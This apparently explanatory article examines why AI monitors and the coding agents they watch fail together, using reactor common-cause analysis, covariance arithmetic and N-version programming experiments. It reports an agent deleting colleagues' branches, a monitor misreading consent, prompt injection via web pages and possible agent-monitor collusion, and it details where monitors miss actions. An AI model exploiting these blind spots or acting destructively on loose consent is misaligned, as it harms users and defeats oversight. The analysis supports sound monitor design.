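# Common-mode stressors that weaken AI monitors and the systems they watch

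## What it means for a monitor and a model to fail together

An AI monitor checks another AI system's inputs, actions or outputs and can flag or block them. It can be a language model, a small classifier, a fixed rule or a person. A monitor protects only if it still works when the system it monitors fails. Some conditions make both more likely to fail at once, and two systems with a common origin tend to fail on the same cases. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem, which they call common-cause failure, since the 1970s, much longer than researchers have studied it in AI.

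A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other software. Suppose a developer asks one to tidy up a company's code repository and leaves it running for the afternoon. A second language model, the monitor, reads the agent's transcript, which is the growing record of instructions, commands and results, and decides whether to allow each risky command before it runs. In the fourth hour, the agent tries to delete several branches (parallel copies of the code) that colleagues are still working on. If the monitor allows the command, the colleagues lose their work.

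Arrangements like this are now common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that the AI company added to its coding agent after incidents including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company turned that monitor on for new sessions of individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

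Language models take in text as tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. It has to hold everything the agent needs, from the developer's first instruction to the output of the latest command. An afternoon's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a monitor that reads all of it has to handle the same length. Some products avoid this problem with guardrails, usually small classifiers that label one piece of text safe or unsafe before it passes. But a guardrail that checks one command at a time can't take into account what the developer asked for three hours earlier.

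A monitor can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm that stops a harmless one. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and designers can often lower that rate only by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's monitor, for example, uses a quick yes-or-no filter, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions from real sessions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

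That 17% is based on only 52 actions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that everyone overlooked. The same monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Part of the gap must come from the difference between the offences, but it is still a reason to distrust any single miss rate. The miss rate that matters for safety is the conditional one, measured on cases where the monitored model (here, the agent) actually misbehaves. A general test set may not resemble those cases.

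### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

Engineers add a monitor for redundancy, so that one safeguard can fail without causing harm. The agent's own good conduct is one safeguard, and the monitor is another. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the benefit with round numbers in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that all ten must fail for harm to follow and that their failures are independent. If the ten always fail on the same occasions, the risk is 0.1, the same as with only one of them.

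Real systems lie somewhere between those extremes. An agent and its monitor fail jointly when the agent misbehaves and the monitor misses it. The probability of this is the rate of misbehaviour times the monitor's miss rate on that misbehaviour. Using the miss rate from a general test set instead assumes independence, meaning that the two miss rates are equal. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in one command out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one in ten of the harmful cases in its test set. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 commands. But if the harmful commands come late in long sessions, where the monitor misses half of them, the true figure is one in 2,000. The estimate would then be five times too low even if both measurements were accurate.

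### What reactor engineers mean by a common cause

Joint failures can happen by chance, but a common-cause failure has a shared explanation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to define the term precisely because such failures disable the duplicate pumps and generators on which a reactor's safety depends. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) traces the idea to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used the term "common-mode failure" for multiple failures that stemmed from one initiating cause, such as a common property, process, environment or external event, and were therefore more likely to occur together. Later practice adopted the term "common-cause failure" and defined it more narrowly as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause within the period for which the plant needs them.

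The older term now also has a narrower sense. *Common mode failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the standard electrical engineering vocabulary, requires the parts to fail in the same manner as well as from a single cause. An agent that deletes a branch and a monitor that approves the deletion have hardly failed in the same manner, so "common-cause" describes their failure better. "Common-mode stressor" follows the broader usage of 1975. A stressor is a condition that varies from case to case and raises the chance of failure. It is common-mode when it raises the failure rates of both the monitored model and its monitor.

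According to the NRC, a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. Its example is a pair of motor-operated valves at a plant with poor control of procedures. One valve fails because somebody set a limit switch wrongly, and the other could fail because somebody packed it wrongly. These failures would share a cause even though they involve different parts, so finding the second valve's limit switch in order does not rule out a common cause. The failures also need not be simultaneous.

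For the same reason, NRC analysts give no credit to a duplicate component that passes a test after the first has failed. This is partly a regulatory convention, because if every success counted as certain, any event short of core damage would score a risk of zero. But the reasoning also applies to the coding agent. If the developer shows the monitor the bare deletion command the next morning and the monitor flags it at once, that shows very little about how it performs in the fourth hour of a session.

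### Stressors that vary and an origin that lasts

The first stressor in the example is length. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures that escape measurement, includes a form of drift in which longer prompts systematically degrade a model's output. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a similar effect in monitors. Two of seven were near-perfect on short agent sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

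Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) attributes this shift in agents to drifting memory and retrieved material, new tool versions, and changes in the environment or workload, which build up over a long deployment. If the company switches to a new deployment tool over the weekend, the agent and the monitor may both face unfamiliar commands on Monday.

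Load is the demand on a system relative to its capacity. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) points out that slow or unavailable services can bring down even a reliable model, and that monitoring can stop without anyone noticing. Designers have to decide in advance whether the system lets an action go ahead (fail-open) or holds it (fail-closed) when a monitor gives no verdict.

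People also become less reliable monitors as they review more requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one approval request contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% overall, with no decline over the session. The testers may have been careless because they were not guarding their own code. Still, a condition that weakens one monitor can leave another unaffected, so whether a stressor is common-mode depends on the particular pair.

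A model's lineage consists of its base model, its developer, its training data, and any model its developers trained it to imitate. Length, shift and load are stresses that can change within hours, whereas lineage stays fixed. Shared lineage makes two systems respond alike to any stress.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) made a similar distinction for autonomous vehicles, before language-model agents existed. It considers five independent sensors, each with precision and recall of 0.9 (nine in ten of its detections are real, and it finds nine in ten of the real objects). A majority vote among them raises both figures to 0.991. Rain makes every sensor worse, but the sensors are unlikely to make the same errors, so the vehicle's software has a good chance of spotting them. An object missing from the training data is more dangerous, because all the sensors may fail to identify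 it and so agree on a wrong picture of the road.

Two unrelated systems will fail together more often than their average failure rates imply if a common stressor makes both worse in the same hours. Shared lineage can add to joint failure even when conditions are steady, because it makes both systems err on the same cases. A developer can anticipate some stressors, for example by counting the tokens in a transcript, but shared lineage doesn't change over time, so tracking conditions won't reveal it.

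Shared lineage and a shared stressor can also combine to cause a failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writing about digital control systems in nuclear plants, defines a common-cause failure as concurrent failures that occur when one specific event triggers a single systematic fault or several causally related faults. In the coding example, the inherited weakness would be the fault and the long transcript would be the trigger. This definition doesn't cover every case, since heavy load can make two systems fail even when they share no fault.

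Anthropic's own monitor may show what an inherited weakness looks like. Both the monitor and the agent it checks run on the company's Claude models. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It took a loose request such as "clean up the PR" (a bundle of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, as the agent had done before it. Their common lineage could explain the shared mistake, but the requests may also have been ambiguous enough to mislead a monitor of any origin, and 52 cases from one company are not enough to separate the two explanations.

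### The argument from monoculture

Several groups raised this concern about AI in 2025. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* warned that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, just when people are likely to hand more of the checking to AI. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weak points. Because these techniques mostly concern how developers train a model, and the comparison leaves out runtime monitoring, their arithmetic is more relevant to monitors than their tally of shared weak points.

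The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a multi-agent version of this problem in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). In what the report calls monoculture collapse, agents that run on the same or similar language models fail on the same inputs, and their agreement is mistaken for reliability. In the report's hypothetical example, a bank has five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, the system reports high confidence because they agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors notice. According to Reid and colleagues, buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope, because different base models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data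 and similar training methods.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer, extends the argument to language models that judge other language models. It advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that the idea was largely theoretical in mid-2025. Measurements have since given it some support. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, for instance, when two models both answered a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

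What holds for the bank's five fraud agents may not hold for a coding agent and its monitor. The fraud agents do similar work and in effect vote, whereas a monitor has a different job and different instructions from the agent it watches, and may see different material. It could therefore recognise as harmful an action that the same model would have taken in the agent's place. Only tests on pairs of agents and monitors can show how much of the shared weakness remains when the roles differ.

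### Cascades, single points of failure and collusion

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Reid and colleagues give the example of a power cut in which one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another announces to the public that power is back. Residents switch everything on and the substation fails again. In the coding example, a cascade would occur if the agent wrote a confident but false note that the branches were abandoned, and the monitor believed it.

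Anthropic guards against this by removing the agent's own prose from what the monitor sees. It also removes the results of commands, to address a different danger. If the agent and the monitor both read a web page with hidden hostile instructions, the page could mislead each of them separately, making it a common cause rather than the start of a cascade. Neither removal helps if the two models share a loose notion of what "clean up" permits.

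A single point of failure is one component whose loss disables the whole system. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a teaching text, describes common-cause failure as creating a single point of failure, which is accurate for a shared power supply or server. An engineer can identify such a part and install a second one. A long transcript isn't a component that can be duplicated, and adding a second monitor with the same weakness for length helps little. A shared server that fails completely may even be harmless, since the agent stops too. The danger is a partial outage that disables a fail-open monitor but leaves the agent running.

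Collusion means that the agent and the monitor work together against the people who rely on them. Reid and colleagues discuss it under conflicts between agents' goals, separately from monoculture. Joint failure under stress requires no goal, message or agreement between the two systems, so cutting every channel between them would not prevent it. In both cases, the log shows a harmful command followed by an approval. An investigator can start to tell the cases apart by replaying the command. If the monitor approves it at the end of a four-hour transcript but blocks it when only the developer's request comes before it, the transcript's length is a much more likely cause than collusion.

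## The probability of joint failure

When an agent's rate of misbehaviour and its monitor's miss rate rise in the same conditions, multiplying their averages understates the probability that the agent misbehaves and the monitor misses it.

### Averages and covariance

Let s stand for the condition in which a case arises, such as a short or a long transcript. Let a(s) be the monitored model's failure rate in that condition, and let m(s) be the monitor's miss rate there, measured on a general collection of bad actions from the same condition. Assume for now that the two fail independently within any one condition, which means that the model's own bad actions are no harder to catch than the others in the collection. Joint failure in condition s then has probability a(s) × m(s). The overall rate is the average of that product over all conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs. Writing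 E for this kind of average:

P(joint failure) = E[a(s)m(s)] = E[a(s)] × E[m(s)] + Cov(a, m)

The last term is the covariance of the two rates, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the rates tend to be high in the same conditions, negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero if either rate is constant.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's work takes place in very long transcripts, which make both the agent and its monitor worse.

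| Condition | Share of cases | Agent misbehaves (a) | Monitor misses (m) | Joint failure (a × m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcript | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Very long transcript | 5% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0145 | 0.0775 | 0.0035 |

The two averages multiply to 0.0011, but the true rate of joint failure is 0.0035, about three times as much. The covariance makes up the difference of 0.0024. Long transcripts account for 5% of the cases, about a third of the misbehaviour and 86% of the joint failures.

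The monitor's average miss rate is 7.8%, but its conditional miss rate, on the cases where the agent actually misbehaves, is 0.0035 divided by 0.0145, or 24%. The rates differ because the agent misbehaves disproportionately in long transcripts, where the monitor is weakest. A developer who reproduced the mix of short and long transcripts exactly and planted one bad action in each would still measure 7.8%.

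This affects which monitor a developer should buy. A rival monitor that missed 15% of bad actions at every length would have twice the original monitor's miss rate on the test set. But it would let through 15% of the agent's misbehaviour instead of 24%, and the probability of joint failure would fall from 0.0035 to 0.0022. The original monitor's weakness on long transcripts would also matter much less with an agent that misbehaved in 1.45% of cases regardless of length. The probability of joint failure would then drop back to 0.0011, although the monitor would still miss 60% of bad actions in long transcripts.

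### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Engineers first worked out this mathematics for software that keeps aircraft flying. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the finished versions vote on each output. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that doesn't follow. They imagined a whole population of programmers who might have received the job. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. If a manager picks two teams at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, this gives:

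P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This is the covariance identity with the same function in both places, so the covariance is a variance. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in any realistic case, two separately written programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates implies. If the first program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the second more likely to fail too.

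Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins. In one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and in another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But the chance of two tails is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, which is 0.26 rather than 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

Even programs that rarely fail can fail together far more often than independence predicts. As an illustration, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs in which 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on about four inputs in 100 million. The identity gives six in a million, about 145 times as many. For five programs that vote,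 independence predicts an improvement of more than five orders of magnitude over a single program, but the improvement under the assumed distribution is about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution because they had no data from which to estimate one, but the figures show how little variation in difficulty it takes to make the independence calculation badly wrong.

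A company that buys its agent and its monitor from unconnected developers is like a manager who hires two separate teams.

### When the monitor is strong where the model is weak

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population, so whatever was hard for one was equally hard, on average, for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. In their analysis, each version can come from a different method of development, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, gives the result:

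P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

With two different functions, the last term can be positive or negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for programs made by method A tend to be easy for those made by method B. Two versions could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller describe as theoretically possible.

Ideally, a monitor is most reliable where the agent is most likely to act badly. If the same agent as before had a monitor with the same average miss rate of 7.8% but with its strengths reversed, so that it missed only 1% of bad actions in very long transcripts and 8.1% in ordinary ones, the probability of joint failure would be 0.0008. That is below the 0.0011 that independence would give, and the conditional miss rate would be 5.7% instead of 24%. A developer might get something like this by sending every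 transcript above a certain length to a slower, more careful check, provided that check copes better with length.

Assuming a negative covariance without measuring it would be rash. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one experiment and a negative correlation in data from another, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. In 2001, they saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They considered it reasonable to make the weaker claim that two different methods will never have identical difficulty functions, so forcing the versions to differ should help at least a little if the methods are equally good.

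Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who has found an excellent method A and looks for the method most unlike it. Method B may fail mostly on different inputs and still be so much less reliable overall that a version made with A and one made with B fail together more often than two separate versions made with A. Someone choosing a monitor faces the same trade-off. An unusual monitor with a high miss rate everywhere can miss more of the agent's failures than a good monitor that shares some of the agent's weaknesses.

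### Shared lineage inside each condition

So far the agent and the monitor have failed independently once the condition is known. Shared lineage can break that assumption, even among transcripts of equal length. Littlewood and colleagues handle this by splitting the covariance into two parts:

P(joint failure) = E[a(s)] × E[m(s)] + covariance between conditions + average covariance within conditions

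Common-mode stressors produce the middle term. The final term covers anything else that makes the monitor and the system it watches fail on the same cases within a condition, including shared lineage. The split works for any consistent way of sorting cases. Examples in the survey include sorting a plant's demands by production and maintenance phases, or even by night and day shift.

Suppose the monitor in the table misses 5% of a general collection of bad actions in ordinary transcripts but 10% of the agent's own, because it shares some of the agent's mistaken ideas about what users allow. The probability of joint failure then rises from 0.0035 to 0.0040. The increase is modest because most joint failures already occur in long transcripts. If the company banned long transcripts, the shared ideas would double the probability of joint failure, from 0.0005 to 0.001.

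A developer who measures a(s) and m(s) separately for each condition and sums their products will account for the effect of the stressor but not that of lineage. Littlewood and colleagues expected the covariance within a class of inputs to usually be positive, since one class tends to pose similar problems to both sets of designers. They therefore proposed such a sum as a claim limit, the lowest joint failure rate that a regulator should let a developer claim. Finding the actual rate requires running both systems on the same cases and counting the joint failures.

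### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess pumps and valves rarely know how failure rates vary from one condition to the next. The beta-factor model, which dates from 1975, avoids the question by putting a single number in place of the covariance. Each unit fails on demand with probability Q. A fixed share β of those failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the remaining failures are independent. A redundant pair fails with probability:

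P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, common causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both pumps fail, and independent failures contribute 0.009², or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.00108, whereas multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities would give 0.0001. Adding a third pump would lower the total only to about 0.001, because the common causes would disable it too. Analysts usually estimate β from plant records.

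The formula suits identical pumps. According to the NRC, the components that analysts group together for this purpose are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It then makes sense to give them all the same Q and β, and to treat their failures as the same sort of event.

No single β describes a model and its monitor, because they do different jobs and fail at different rates. In the long-transcript example, the agent fails in 1.45% of cases and the monitor misses 7.75% of bad actions. A beta-factor calculation reproduces their joint failure rate of 0.35% only if common causes contribute about 0.26%, which is 18% of the agent's failure rate but only 3% of the monitor's.

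β would also change with the mix of work. If very long transcripts grew from 5% to 10% of the work, the agent's β would rise from 18% to 27%, even though neither system had changed. And because β is a share of failures, it can't fall below zero, so the formula can't represent a monitor that is strongest where the agent is weakest. The formula is still useful as a warning that even a small share of common failures quickly dominates the failure rate of a redundant system.

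### What each extra checker adds

A developer who is dissatisfied with one monitor may add several more. Franklin and Jain (2026), in *The Universe of Universes*, give a formula for the number of independent models that N correlated ones are worth when they vote:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of models, where correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. Adding more models raises the effective number toward 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case, but never beyond it.

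Statisticians use this expression to measure how much averaging reduces random error. It is exact for that purpose but less reliable for estimating the probability of rare joint failures. Suppose that two monitors each miss one bad action in 100 and that their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The formula counts them as 1.33 independent monitors, which gives a joint miss probability of 0.01 to the power of 1.33, or about 0.002. The actual probability is 0.01² plus a covariance of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.005. The effective number shows that ten similar monitors give less protection than ten independent ones, but it is a poor way to calculate the risk that they all fail together.

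Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, asked whether a large enough group of language models could eliminate errors altogether. They studied yes-or-no questions and gave each model a hidden score on each question:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is common to all the models and reflects how hard the question is. The other part, ξ, is separate for each model. Both are random draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold set by its accuracy. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large group is:

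Error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For models that are each 80% accurate, the floor is about 13% with a correlation of 0.55 and 3% with a correlation of 0.2. Both figures apply even with the best possible rule for combining the answers.

The floor exists because a large group averages out the separate parts of the scores but not the common part. Some questions are so hard that each model is more likely to be wrong than right, and on those, extra votes make a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had found the same effect in programs that vote on an output. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population of possible versions would fail. If such inputs are common enough, adding versions eventually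 makes the system worse.

The ρ in the error floor is a correlation between hidden scores. It is usually higher than the correlation between errors, so a developer can't use it in a formula that requires the error correlation.

The floor also doesn't apply to the miss rate by itself if any single monitor can block an action. Under the same assumptions, each extra monitor adds another chance to catch a bad action, so the miss rate keeps falling, though slowly. But harmless actions also have to get past every monitor, so the false alarm rate keeps rising.

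### Choosing members that add information

If correlation limits how low the probability of joint failure can go, choosing a better mix of models may help more than adding more models. Turkmen and colleagues proved that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy when errors are independent. For correlated models, they used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Their method starts with the model whose answers reveal most about the correct answer, then repeatedly adds the model that reveals most beyond what the chosen models already reveal.

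A candidate model's contribution to the models already chosen has three parts, provided that the models' errors don't depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no. The contribution increases with how much the candidate's answers reveal on their own, decreases with their overlap with the chosen models' answers, and increases with any dependence between its errors and theirs. Dependent errors can help because a regular pattern of errors makes it easier for the combining rule to work out which answer is correct. Penalising all overlap would also penalise good models, which agree largely because they are right.

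Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on 4,183 medical exam questions. They turned each one into two yes-or-no questions, one about the correct answer and one about a wrong answer, and put them to twelve language models. They used 80% of the results to estimate the information terms and the rest for testing. With five models, the method's error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one typical run it chose two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families, whereas ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. A version that rewarded accuracy and penalised overlap, but gave no credit for related errors, added weak models for variety, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

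The improvement is real but small. It was similar on a test of general knowledge, where six models chosen by the method had an error rate of 14.1% instead of 14.9%. Using all twelve models on the medical questions made the results worse. The combining rule has to learn which answer is more likely for each pattern of votes, and twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, but there were only about 6,700 results to learn from.

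Choosing monitors this way would be harder. It requires measuring how well a candidate catches the monitored model's own misbehaviour, especially actions that the existing monitors miss. Labelled examples of real misbehaviour are much scarcer than exam questions, and Anthropic had only 52.

### A monitor that might be perfect

Most of these calculations depend on a covariance or correlation that is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an arrangement that avoids the problem. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary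 system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Even so:

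P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The probabilities can be multiplied because the simple channel either contains a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the complex channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but the failure isn't evidence about whether the simple channel is perfect. In the covariance identity, the constant pB replaces m(s), which changes with the condition, so the covariance is zero.

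Dependence can still arise through the people who estimate the two probabilities. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and lose confidence in the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that both are certain to fail if such a fault exists. The bound becomes roughly C + pA × pB. With what they consider plausible values of one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for pA and one in 100 for pB, the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. Reducing pA and pB to one in 10,000 each would lower their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above one in 100,000.

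The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most the working system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for shared parts such as sensors. False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor creates that risk by itself. If a false alarm would be very harmful, Littlewood and Rushby would require much stronger evidence that the monitor never raises one.

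No language-model monitor comes close to being plausibly perfect. Anthropic's is known to miss harmful actions, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound on joint failure is the agent's own failure rate. A fixed rule that rejects every command to delete a remote branch is a better candidate. Suppose the agent attempts such a deletion in one command out of 1,000, and engineers put the chance of a gap in the rule at one in 100. Leaving aside shared faults, the rate of unauthorised deletions is then at most the product of the two, or one in 100,000 commands. The length of the transcript makes no difference, since the rule checks only the command. But the bound covers only this kind of harm, and the agent might destroy the same work by overwriting the branch.

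Littlewood and Rushby recognised this limit. A monitor can check a property perfectly even if the property is a poor sign of danger. How well the property indicates danger varies from case to case, so the property has a reliability, like any ordinary component, and can't count as perfect.

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a time. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays. It had followed its specification exactly, but the stalls that endangered the aircraft also caused roll rates that the specification had wrongly ruled out.

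## Experiments with independently written software

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how often separately written programs fail together, but experiments with N-version programming have since provided some. In this method, usually three teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification of what it must do, and the system uses any answer that at least two versions give.

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

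*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false outputs. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any output differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

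Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Programs written at different universities also failed together, so shared lectures don't explain the overlap. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently at those rates, they would probably have shared no failures.

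The counts also yield a conditional failure rate, the kind of figure that matters for a monitor. A version picked at random fails on about 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of inputs where another version has failed, which is 26 times as often. It still gets the other 98% of those inputs right, so voting helped a good deal even though the failures were far from independent. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for single versions and 0.004% for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%.

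Some of the shared faults came from gaps in knowledge. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that students had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem. They also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. The cosine mistake, although four students made it, caused two or more versions to fail together on only eight inputs. Running two programs on the same inputs is therefore a better test of whether they fail together than comparing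 their faults.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group had since rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, using 20 programs from a process much like the one the critics recommended. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives the critics some support. In the NASA experiment, voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of only about four on average. In a later experiment with tighter control of the specification and much more testing, the factor was about thirteen, largely because the programs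 shared fewer faults.

Bishop also thought that the radar problem might be close to a worst case. Many of its conditions are true if any group of points satisfies them, so a mistake about one group stays hidden as long as another group satisfies the condition. When no other group does, mistakes in several versions show up at once, even if they are unrelated. Some of the tenfold excess in joint failures may therefore be specific to this problem.

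### The same problem given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using coding agents instead of 27 programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agent products running 23 different models between them. They asked for three programs, in Pascal, Python and Rust, from every combination of product and model, which made 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the rejected attempts had failed to produce a working program, and only four ran but gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 on a million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

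| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures, single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures, three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as would be expected if failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio isn't evidence that the agents are more diverse, because their worst program failed so often that it alone accounts for most of the 115 overlaps expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs don't have this distortion, and among them Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures where about three would be expected. Of the 210 pairs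 of the agents' programs in which both failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different coding agents.

Two of the 15 conditions caused most of the trouble. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the circle that passes through all three. Many versions always calculated the circle through all three points, so they wrongly classified some sets of points as not fitting. Agents from several companies made this same mistake because the problem is easy to get wrong, not because of a fault in the specification.

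Two other conditions exposed a real ambiguity in the specification, which leaves open whether a program should measure an angle on its inner or outer side. Either choice is correct in exact arithmetic. But every program had to use a comparison function whose rounding tolerance is proportional to the size of the numbers, so the two choices can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs written by one Gemini model measured the opposite side from the reference program and failed. The cosine mistake of the 1980s involved the same comparison function. Knight and Leveson attributed that mistake to weak numerical analysis and insisted that none of the shared faults came from the specification, though whether a passage is ambiguous or merely hard is partly a matter of opinion.

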